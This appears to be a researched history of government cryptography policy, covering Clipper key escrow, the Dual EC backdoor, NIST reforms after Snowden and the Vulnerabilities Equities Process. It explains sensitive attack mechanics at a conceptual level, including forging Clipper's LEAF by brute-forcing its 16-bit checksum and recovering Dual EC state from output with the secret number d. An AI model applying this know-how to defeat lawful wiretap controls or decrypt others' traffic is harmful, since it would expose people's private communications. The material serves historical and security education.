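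Clipper relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else keeps a copy of the key in case the authorities need it. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key of its own, called the unit key. The government split each unit key into two parts and gave them to separate agencies, so that neither could use it alone. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Before the call could begin, the chip also had to send a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained:

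- the chip's serial number, 32 bits long;
- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the session's details, which the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid.

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the devices. To listen to a call, police would record it along with its LEAF and use the family key to read the serial number. They would send the number to the two agencies, which would each return their part of the unit key. With the complete unit key, the police could recover the session key and decrypt the conversation without having to break the cipher.

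The NSA designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, and the government classified it as secret. Publishing it would have revealed techniques the agency used to protect classified information. It would also have let other manufacturers build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but sent no valid LEAF, giving users the strong encryption without the government's means of wiretapping it.

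### Five experts and a secret cipher

People who had distrusted the published S-boxes of DES were unlikely to accept a cipher they could not see. The president therefore directed that respected experts from outside the government examine Skipjack and report publicly on its strength. NIST invited eleven people, on condition that they obtain security clearances and keep the cipher's workings secret, and six declined.

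The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. All were well qualified, but some had an interest in the outcome. Brickell's employer, Sandia, is a government-owned laboratory, and Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone while reviewing the cipher inside it.

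Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) report in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that they met from 21 to 23 June at a research centre near Washington, where Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the cipher, the reason for each feature and the history of its design. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break it explained the team's methods and results. Other NSA staff briefed them on the LEAF, on how the government would generate keys and on how the chips resisted tampering. The reviewers said that everyone was forthcoming.

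They met again from 19 to 21 July and finished their report on 28 July, just over five weeks after they had started. During that time, Denning ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff and suggestions from Martin Hellman, the longstanding critic of DES. Kent visited the agency to compare Skipjack with ciphers that protected classified information. The reviewers acknowledged that a thorough evaluation would have taken "many man-years", so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher and added some checks of their own.

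They concluded that for the next 30 to 40 years there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by trying every key. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, then after 24 halvings, or 36 years, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES had in 1993. The comparison was meant to be reassuring because nobody had yet shown that they could break DES, but the EFF's machine did so only five years later. Even so, the extra bits gave a great deal of protection. The EFF found its DES key in 56 hours, and at the same speed a search of 16.8 million times as many keys would take more than 100,000 years.

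The reviewers also saw no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a method faster than trying every key. They tested for several weaknesses, including vulnerability to differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM had secretly designed DES to resist. They concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, but said the design had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security.

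Outsiders could check the reviewers' verdict on Skipjack from June 1998, when the government published the cipher after giving up on Clipper. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had made differential cryptanalysis public, began work on it at once with three colleagues. Their main result from the first week, reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), was an attack on a version of the cipher without three of its 320 XOR operations (the bit-by-bit comparisons described earlier). The attack broke this version in about a million steps, using 512 messages chosen by the attacker. It did not work on Skipjack itself, so the reviewers' verdict had held up, though the large effect of such a small change might suggest that the designers had left little margin for error.

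### The 16-bit checksum

By then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories with no access to the classified design, had found a serious flaw in another part of the system. After he and a colleague published a factual summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters and gave him a sample of a new encryption card called Tessera. Its chip included all of Clipper's functions, and Blaze could control it directly from his computer. He asked whether he could publish what he found, and to his surprise the NSA agreed.

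Blaze investigated what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a valid LEAF. The chip rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and one in which he had changed a single bit. But a receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the right ones and relied only on the checksum.

A 16-bit checksum has 2^16 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could test random strings on his own card until the card accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The other party's chip would then accept the forged LEAF, and the two could communicate normally. Anyone tapping the line would decrypt the LEAF and find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes the problem.

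Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the number of tries needed, and a 32-bit checksum would have raised it to about 4.3 billion. But the serial number, session key and checksum already filled all 128 bits of the LEAF, so a longer checksum would have required a longer LEAF or fewer bits for the serial number or session key.

AT&T argued that its telephones were less vulnerable than the card because calls were in real time and users could not access the LEAF. NIST (1994) maintained that the government had met its basic aim of secure communications that police could still tap with legal authority. That was true for people who used the devices as intended, but a criminal who knew about wiretaps had a strong reason not to, and Blaze had shown how to defeat the escrow while keeping the strong encryption.

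The five reviewers knew how the LEAF worked and listed its security among the questions for a later, final report on the whole system. Their published conclusions covered only the cipher. A reader could easily have taken the statement that Skipjack was sound as an assurance about Clipper, which the reviewers had not finished examining. They had also warned that disclosing Skipjack would let people build devices without a working LEAF. Blaze could get the same result with an unmodified chip, without knowing how the cipher worked.

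His freedom to publish depended on his employer as well as the NSA. Some AT&T executives could not understand why a company researcher should publicise a flaw in a system the company was selling, but Bell Laboratories' management supported him. He had also sent a draft to his contacts at the NSA, who took it in good humour. In 1994 *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

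Blaze later wrote that key escrow would probably have failed even without his work. A database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for spies, and Clipper needed special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with Clipper. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules and abandoned key escrow.

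### Whether the public could judge the policy

The dispute over Clipper raised the question Inman had answered in 1982, whether people without access to secrets could sensibly debate a policy based on them. In 1992 the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, created by the Computer Security Act, called for a national review of cryptographic policy. Congress commissioned a study from the National Research Council in November 1993 and told the NSA to cooperate fully.

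The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, among them Hellman and Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official. Thirteen received security clearances and attended classified briefings. In its 1996 report, the council described the committee as a stand-in for reasonable people who feared that the secrecy hid the worst. Officials often told such people, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". The committee called this "a plea for trust", made to people who objected that they did not trust the government.

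The cleared members of the National Research Council's committee heard the classified material and concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy "in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". The committee gave the example of briefings on the intelligence activities of particular countries. An official deciding how to deal with one of those countries needed to know its name, but someone thinking about general policy needed to know only that some countries were friendly and others were not. The committee recommended that the government promote the widespread use of cryptography while respecting the legitimate needs of police and intelligence agencies.

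The members admitted that they could not be certain they had heard everything, but they thought they probably had, because several of them knew the agencies' classified work from experience and heard nothing that contradicted that experience. The agencies also had every reason to present their strongest evidence. They had assured the committee that it had all the relevant information, so they could no longer plausibly claim that it would have agreed with them if it had known more.

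This conclusion applied to general policy, and the committee accepted that classified information often mattered in specific cases. The Skipjack cipher was one such case. Anyone could debate whether the government should hold copies of people's keys, but until 1998 the public had to take the word of the NSA and five cleared reviewers that Skipjack was sound.

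## 2004–2015: the Dual EC random number generator

Skipjack turned out to be as strong as the NSA had said, but Dual EC, a random number generator the agency supplied for civilian standards in the following decade, very probably contained a backdoor. NIST published it in 2006 and kept it for six years after outside researchers publicly showed how such a backdoor would work. In September 2013, days after newspapers reported on secret NSA documents about weakening encryption, NIST told people to stop using it.

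Critics of Dual EC could describe its backdoor exactly, whereas critics of DES had to guess what a backdoor in the S-boxes might look like. Anyone who knows a single secret number can use the Dual EC backdoor, but no one has proved whether the NSA kept that number.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A key is useless if an eavesdropper can predict it. Computers follow fixed instructions, so they cannot produce a random key by calculation alone. They collect a small amount of real randomness from physical events and expand it into many numbers with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program needs a random number, the generator calculates an output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can do the same calculations and get every later output.

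Programs reveal some of these numbers. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, each side openly sends the other some random numbers, which make the connection different from every earlier one. They create the secret key using other random numbers, which often come from the same generator moments later. A generator is therefore safe only if nobody can work out its state from its outputs, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*.

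### The algorithm and its secret number

Dual EC uses elliptic curves. Here, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. A rule defines how to add two points on the curve to get a third, and sP means s copies of the point P added together. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s has 77 digits, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from P and sP.

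The algorithm has two fixed, public points, P and Q. If the current state is s₁, then:

- the output is the x-coordinate of s₁Q, without its first 16 bits;
- the next state, s₂, is the x-coordinate of s₁P.

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of s₁Q but needs s₁P. The curve's structure guarantees that some number d exists for which P = dQ. Finding d from the two points is as hard as finding s from sP, but whoever created the points could have picked the number first and calculated one point from the other. Someone who knows d can get from one output to the next state in three steps:

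1. Put the x-coordinate into the curve's equation to find the whole point, R = s₁Q.
2. Multiply it by d. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
3. Take the x-coordinate of s₁P, which is s₂.

The small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, illustrates this with P = (5, 1). On this curve, 19 copies of any point add up to zero, so 20P equals P. Suppose the designer secretly sets Q to 4P and the victim's state is 2. For simplicity, the example keeps all the bits of the output.

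| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's secret number | 5Q = 20P = P | d = 5 |
| Victim's output | 2Q = 8P = (13, 7) | 13 |
| Victim's next state | 2P = (6, 3) | 6 |
| Attacker's calculation from the output | 5 × 8P = 40P = 2P = (6, 3) | 6 |
| Next output, which the attacker can now predict | 6Q = 24P = 5P = (9, 16) | 9 |

The output 13 also fits a second point, (13, 10). Multiplying that point by 5 gives (6, 14), which has the same x-coordinate as before, so the attacker gets the right state either way.

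The 16 discarded bits provide little protection. On the smallest of the three curves in the standard, an x-coordinate has 256 bits, so the generator outputs 240 of them, or 30 bytes. The attacker tries all 2^16, or 65,536, possible values of the missing bits. About half of them match no point on the curve, which leaves about 32,000 candidates. For each one, the attacker calculates the next output and compares it with what the victim sent. Discarding half of the x-coordinate would have raised the number of guesses to 2^128, about 3 × 10^38, and made the secret number useless to the attacker.

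### How the design became a standard

X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry, began work on random number generators in 1998. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work made very little progress at first and eventually became mainly a project of NIST and the NSA. The NSA's contributions included Dual EC, with P and Q already chosen. Academics could hardly comment because X9 did not make its documents public.

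The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting its own standard, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted on the draft in 2003 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement based on the X9 text. In 2005, ISO adopted a standard that included Dual EC. NIST followed in June 2006 with Special Publication 800-90, which specified four generators, including Dual EC. The publication listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, as its authors. Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that named the NSA as the source of Dual EC.

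Kelsey lacked expertise in elliptic curves and said so in an internal draft, where he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key would be a number linking P and Q, and anyone who had it could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

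The other way of choosing Q would have shown that nobody knew how it relates to P. The designer publishes an ordinary string of text, scrambles it with a public one-way function and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Bernstein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for forbidding Johnson to discuss this method.

Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the Dual EC backdoor, and ways to use and prevent it, in a patent application in January 2005. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the X9 group the same year. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

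NIST added instructions for generating new points but recommended against using them. Under a separate rule, products had to use the NSA's points to get the government certification that many federal buyers demanded. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever generated their own points.

A second warning, about bias, came in March 2006, when the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that some outputs of Dual EC were more likely than others, a basic fault in a random number generator. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on this result in May. Discarding more bits would have removed the bias and also closed the backdoor. The NSA said that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

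Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, attributed the failure partly to NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked. He also blamed a small editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism, and a wish to keep existing products compliant. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was harsher in an assessment published by NIST (2014). He wrote that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" and that trusting the agency not to build a backdoor was "a serious mistake", but he found no sign that NIST had acted in bad faith.

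NIST staff told Felten and his fellow reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual EC had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Unlike the first question, the second did not require them to judge the NSA's intentions. The same publication included three other generators, so NIST could have dropped Dual EC with little disruption to most users.

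### The public warning of 2007

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk on Dual EC titled *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They could not test the attack on the NSA's Q because they did not know its secret number, so they chose their own and calculated a new Q from it. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state.

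Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They did not know how the designer had chosen Q, or whether the designer knew the number behind it. They suggested discarding more bits or generating a new random Q for each instance of the generator.

That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the algorithm in place. It treated this lack of evidence as a reason for confidence, although such evidence could hardly have existed outside the NSA, and NIST could have made the design provably safe in its own publication.

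An earlier revision had also made the backdoor easier to use. Under the 2006 text, a program could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. This often broke the link between one output and the next state. In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request, which restored the link, although an attacker still had to guess the extra data. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that a simpler change would have protected them more fully without helping an attacker.

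By then, most cryptographers did not expect Dual EC to be used, because it was slow and biased as well as suspect. Yet more than 50 certified products or software components eventually included it.

### The documents of 2013

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. One of them, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), was a budget request for a signals intelligence (SIGINT) programme of the same name. The agency asked for $254.9 million for the 2013 financial year, after receiving $275.4 million the year before. It planned to use some of the money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" used by its targets and to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

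The budget request is strong evidence that the NSA had a policy of weakening commercial products and shaping standards, but it does not name Dual EC, NIST or any company. The link to Dual EC comes from *The New York Times*, which reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007. According to the newspaper, the NSA wrote the standard, pushed it on the international group and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

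### RSA's contract and its denial

RSA Security sold BSAFE, an encryption toolkit that other companies built into their products. The company had led a campaign against the Clipper chip in the 1990s, but it made Dual EC the default random number generator in BSAFE, so developers who didn't change the settings got the NSA's design.

In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) cited two people familiar with the contract who said that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that made Dual EC the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Former employees told Reuters that business managers had handled the deal and that many of the engineers who might have objected had already left. Several of them said that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

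RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a "known flawed random number generator" into its products. It also denied ever making a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". It said it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in improving encryption, and that customers could always choose another generator. It said it relied on NIST "as the arbiter" after the 2007 warning.

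This statement does not contradict most of the Reuters report. RSA denied knowing that the algorithm was flawed or intending to weaken its own software, but it did not deny receiving $10 million or agreeing to make Dual EC the default. Its denial is consistent with the employees' account that officials had misled the company. It is less clear when the deal was made. The revenue figures in the Reuters report suggest about 2006, two years after RSA says it decided to make Dual EC the default, and neither RSA nor the NSA has published the contract.

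Such a payment could influence the standard as well as the product. Reuters reported that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, and that the NSA then used early adoption within the government as an argument for approval. RSA later defended keeping the algorithm by pointing to NIST's approval. NIST had trusted the NSA and wanted to avoid disrupting existing users, but nobody outside the NSA had checked where Q came from.

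At least nine security experts withdrew as speakers from RSA's 2014 conference over the NSA allegations, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

### What the attack cost in practice

In April 2014, Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014) posted *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, in which they generated their own points and carried out the attack. A month later Richard George, former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, told an audience that he had challenged critics to do this "in real life" and that nobody had done it.

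Programs use TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, through shared software libraries. The researchers studied OpenSSL, Microsoft's SChannel and two versions of BSAFE. In each library, they replaced the standard points with a pair whose secret number they knew. They then set the library up as a web server and used a 16-processor cluster to try to recover the keys to its encrypted connections.

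| Library and circumstances | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|
| BSAFE for the C language | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, after seeing an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, from a single connection | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), all extra data known | 1.2 seconds |
| OpenSSL (repaired), exact microsecond unknown | 83 minutes |

The times differ mainly because the libraries reveal different amounts of output. The C version of BSAFE sends 60 consecutive bytes in the open, so an attacker sees a whole 30-byte output and has to guess only the 16 discarded bits. The Java version sends 28 consecutive bytes, which leaves 32 of the 256 bits to guess, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. OpenSSL mixes in extra data, including the time in microseconds, which the attacker must also guess.

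Checkoway and colleagues had to repair OpenSSL's Dual EC code before they could attack it. The code failed its own self-test every time, even though the library had passed government certification, so probably hardly anyone had used it. The generator worked in the other libraries. An attacker could record traffic and decrypt it later, and most of the attacks would take less than a minute with about 1,000 processors.

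The NSA had also supported a change to TLS that would have made the attack faster. In 2008 an NSA employee, Margaret Salter, co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, under which each side would send more random data unencrypted. The Defense Department funded the proposal and said it wanted "cryptographic parity", which the proposal did not define. For an attacker who knew d, the extra data would have cut the computation by a factor of about 65,000. Extended Random never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option.

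### What is proved and what is inferred

The mathematics is certain, and the experiments show that anyone who knows d can use the backdoor in real software. Emails and NIST's account establish that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points, opposed a method that would have ruled out a backdoor, and asked NIST to keep Dual EC when others raised concerns.

The claim that the NSA deliberately kept d is an inference, though a strong one. Felten called a trapdoor created by the NSA "highly likely". The inference rests on the agency's conduct over Q, the budget request, the newspaper's account of the memos and the reported payment to RSA. Nobody has published d. If someone did, anyone could confirm it at once by multiplying Q by d and comparing the result with P. The NSA could not now prove that it never kept d, because outsiders cannot tell whether a number has been destroyed or hidden.

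The NSA has never admitted to building a backdoor into Dual EC, and it declined to comment on the RSA contract. By July 2015, as far as Bernstein and colleagues knew, the agency had not explained why it told Johnson to keep quiet or why certified products had to use its points. George's innocent explanation was that the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected nobody else to, because the algorithm "looks ugly" and is very slow. That might explain why the NSA wanted it in a standard, but not why the agency would pay a company to make it the default for other people.

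### A stranger changes the lock

The NSA wrote in its SIGINT Enabling budget request that for "the consumer and other adversaries" the altered systems' "security remains intact". The idea was that only the agency could use the weaknesses. Felten disputed this for the suspected trapdoors in NIST's standards, which he thought also made users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services.

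In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* describes one part of the code as a conventional backdoor in the password checker, which let an intruder log in remotely. The other part let a passive eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

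Researchers compared Juniper's repaired software with the earlier version. CIO reported that the repair restored one constant to an older value, and that the German security researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified this constant as Q. ScreenOS had been using Dual EC all along. Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that someone had altered the code in 2012.

Juniper had said in 2013 that its use of Dual EC was safe because it had generated its own Q instead of using the NSA's and fed the output through a second, unrelated generator. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) found that a flaw made the code skip the second generator, so the firewalls sent out raw Dual EC output. Starting with a 2008 release, anyone who had chosen Q could attack them. The researchers installed their own Q on a real NetScreen device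 and decrypted a VPN session using only that session's traffic.

The intruder therefore only had to replace one constant with another, whose secret number the intruder presumably knew. This did not require inventing a way to break the encryption or finding out anyone else's secret number. The firewalls kept working normally, and Juniper announced the change about three years later. If anyone knew the secret number for Juniper's original Q, that number would no longer have worked on the altered devices.

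Juniper did not use the NSA's Q, so its case does not show that an outsider stole or guessed the NSA's number. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone knew the number behind Juniper's original Q, either. But an attacker with access to the software did not need that number, because they could replace Q with one whose number they knew. NIST had removed Dual EC from its standard in June 2015, six months before Juniper's customers learned that someone might have been reading their traffic.

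## 2013–2020: reforms after the Snowden disclosures

NIST removed a bad algorithm, Dual EC, from its standard, but it still depended on the NSA's expertise. The NSA was still responsible for both spying and defense, and officials still decided in secret which software flaws to keep for spying. Between 2013 and 2020, NIST and the White House tried to reform these arrangements. NIST made the NSA's role in its standards easier to see. Obama's advisers proposed separating the NSA's defensive arm from its spying arm, but the agency merged the two instead.

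### NIST's advisers and the rules of 2016

In February 2014 NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to have experts examine how NIST made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven, including Edward Felten, Vint Cerf of Google and Ronald Rivest, whose research proposal had worried the NSA in 1980. Each wrote a separate assessment because federal law barred the group from issuing a joint one.

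The experts praised NIST's frankness, but they could not see everything. The NSA had to review its correspondence with NIST before NIST could give it to them, which gave the NSA some control over the evidence about its influence. Nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting. NIST also acknowledged that some of the NSA's comments on draft standards had never entered the public record.

In its July 2014 report, published by NIST, the Visiting Committee concluded that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It told NIST to hire more cryptographers and, if any requirement to work with the NSA hindered NIST's independence, to seek changes to that requirement. Cerf added that the NSA must not be able to coerce or veto NIST.

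NIST and the NSA had already loosened one such requirement. The 1989 memorandum required work on disputed standards to stop, but the corresponding paragraph of the 2010 version left this rule out. Felten thought the 2010 version fitted the law better. A joint group still had to review NIST's technical plans for national security implications before they were made public.

The experts also discussed 15 elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for NIST's standards. The agency had produced the ones meant to be random by putting a starting number, or seed, through a public one-way function, and NIST had repeated the calculation. This was better evidence against tampering than anyone had for the points in Dual EC, but it did not rule out that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. If one curve in a billion were weak, the NSA would have needed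 about a billion tries. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried, but researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical.

NIST (2015) reported back to its advisers, and after two rounds of public comment it adopted new rules in March 2016. NIST promised to publish every draft standard for comment, usually for 30 to 90 days, and to answer the comments publicly. It also promised to credit any agency that designed an algorithm or significantly affected a standard, even where the law protected the names of individual NSA employees. Finally, it said it would analyse the constants in a proposed design and ask for mathematical proofs of security.

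Under these rules, NIST would have had to name the NSA as the designer of Dual EC and examine where P and Q came from, which would have made the algorithm much harder to approve. But the law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and the two agencies' technical staff continued to meet every month. NIST promised only to make "every effort" to publish a meaningful summary if secret information affected a standard. It called formal procedures "necessary but insufficient".

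NIST also promised to review the rules every five years. The document history in NIST (2016) lists only the original version, although NIST could have reviewed the rules without changing them. Suspicion persisted into 2022, when Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who had written the history of Dual EC, sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in choosing ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers.

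### Advice to split the NSA, and a merger

In August 2013 President Obama appointed five people to review American surveillance, and they published their report that December. According to the White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), they made 46 recommendations, including one to turn the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department.

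The President's Review Group based this advice on a change in technology. During the Cold War the two sides mostly used separate equipment, so the NSA could attack Soviet systems while secretly fixing American ones. By 2013 soldiers, companies and foreign targets were all using the same phones and software. The military could order its own staff to repair a flaw in secret, but nobody could quietly repair millions of privately owned computers. A public fix would protect those computers but reveal the flaw to the targets. The group concluded that spying and defence now conflicted "more fundamentally than before".

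The members thought that staff who had found a way into a system might resist a fix that shut them out. They also thought managers were biased towards break-ins over defence, because a successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials can see, while good defence mostly means that nothing happens. Outside experts had told the members that they did not trust the NSA's commitment to defence, and companies needed to trust whoever helped secure their networks.

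People who break into systems learn how to protect them, which was a good argument for keeping the two together. The group accepted this but said staff could keep sharing techniques after a split. It would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security but expected Congress to object.

Its members also wanted the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to have separate leaders. The White House had rejected this before the report came out, according to *US to keep NSA and cyber command chief's job unified* (2013).

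The group recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine" efforts to create encryption standards, and that it not weaken generally available commercial software. Lawfare, a national security law website, called this the most significant but also the most obscure recommendation in a chapter made up largely of platitudes. Obama made no commitment on encryption standards when he announced his surveillance reforms in January 2014.

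The group undercut its own advice by saying it knew of no government-created vulnerability in such software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. It also accepted the NSA's assurance that the agency did not engineer weaknesses into the algorithms protecting global commerce. Three months earlier, newspapers had published the NSA's SIGINT Enabling budget request. The statement about users' exposure could still be true if the NSA believed that only it could use its backdoors, but the assurance is hard to reconcile with the evidence on Dual EC.

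In February 2016 the NSA announced a reorganisation called NSA21, which merged its defensive and spying directorates into a single operations directorate. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) objected that such a lasting choice should not be left to congressional intelligence committees working mostly in secret.

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended the merger in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. He said that friendly and enemy networks were no longer separate, a fact the Review Group had used to argue against the merger. Because "there's only one global network", he argued, lessons from offence should serve defence, and the reverse. He also argued that the merger would make the spies answerable for defence. Dickie George, who had once led the defensive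 arm, said that technical staff on both sides had always worked together and that the main problem would be how outsiders saw the merger.

Inglis acknowledged that a large organisation might overwhelm a small one. The historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop that the spying directorate was about twice the size of the defensive one, which he thought the agency was demoting. He still expected its relations with companies to continue much as before. The defensive directorate had, for example, spent almost two years helping Microsoft deal with a technique that let intruders reuse stolen login data.

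Three years later, on 1 October 2019, the NSA partly reversed course by opening a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, which gave defence its own leader and public identity again. It was meant to combine defence with foreign intelligence, and Neuberger reported to the same director as the agency's intelligence staff. The change therefore addressed Aid's concern that defence had lost status, but not the Review Group's concern about conflicting interests.

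### How the government decides which flaws to keep

The President's Review Group also recommended that officials get software makers to fix almost every zero-day quickly. An agency could briefly use one to gather important intelligence, but only after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the case.

The U.S. government had formally adopted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and classified its rules as secret. The public first saw much of them in 2015, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained the government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) through a lawsuit. The White House published a full charter on 15 November 2017. By then, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked a collection of the NSA's hacking tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017), and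 attackers had used some of them around the world.

Under the charter, the board has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense and Justice, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and runs the secretariat. An agency that finds a new flaw sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret, and the others normally have five working days to agree or object. If they can't reach a consensus, they vote, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

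| Interest | What the board asks |
|---|---|
| Defence | How many people use the product? How much harm could the flaw do? Are others likely to find it, and would users install a fix? |
| Spying, policing and military operations | How valuable is the flaw? Could the agency get the same result another way? |
| Commerce | How would companies react if they learned that the government had known? |
| Foreign relations | How would other countries react? |

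The charter does not give the interests any numerical weight, and reasonable people could weigh them very differently. For example, a flaw in a product that hundreds of millions of people use is dangerous to leave open, but it is also valuable to spies for the same reason.

It also exempts some flaws that are subject to agreements with foreign partners or contractors, or that are part of sensitive operations, and puts the details in a classified annex. An agency can therefore buy a break-in tool without getting the right to disclose how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

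The charter described how decisions were supposed to be made, but not their outcomes. The NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure did not show how dangerous the rest were, or whether the agency had used the others before disclosing them. Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring some statistics to be made public. The first, published in 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret.

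### EternalBlue and the Windows flaw of 2020

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to run programs on another machine without its user doing anything. In May 2017 Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that it produced exceptional intelligence and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

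The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had taken its hacking tool EternalBlue. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

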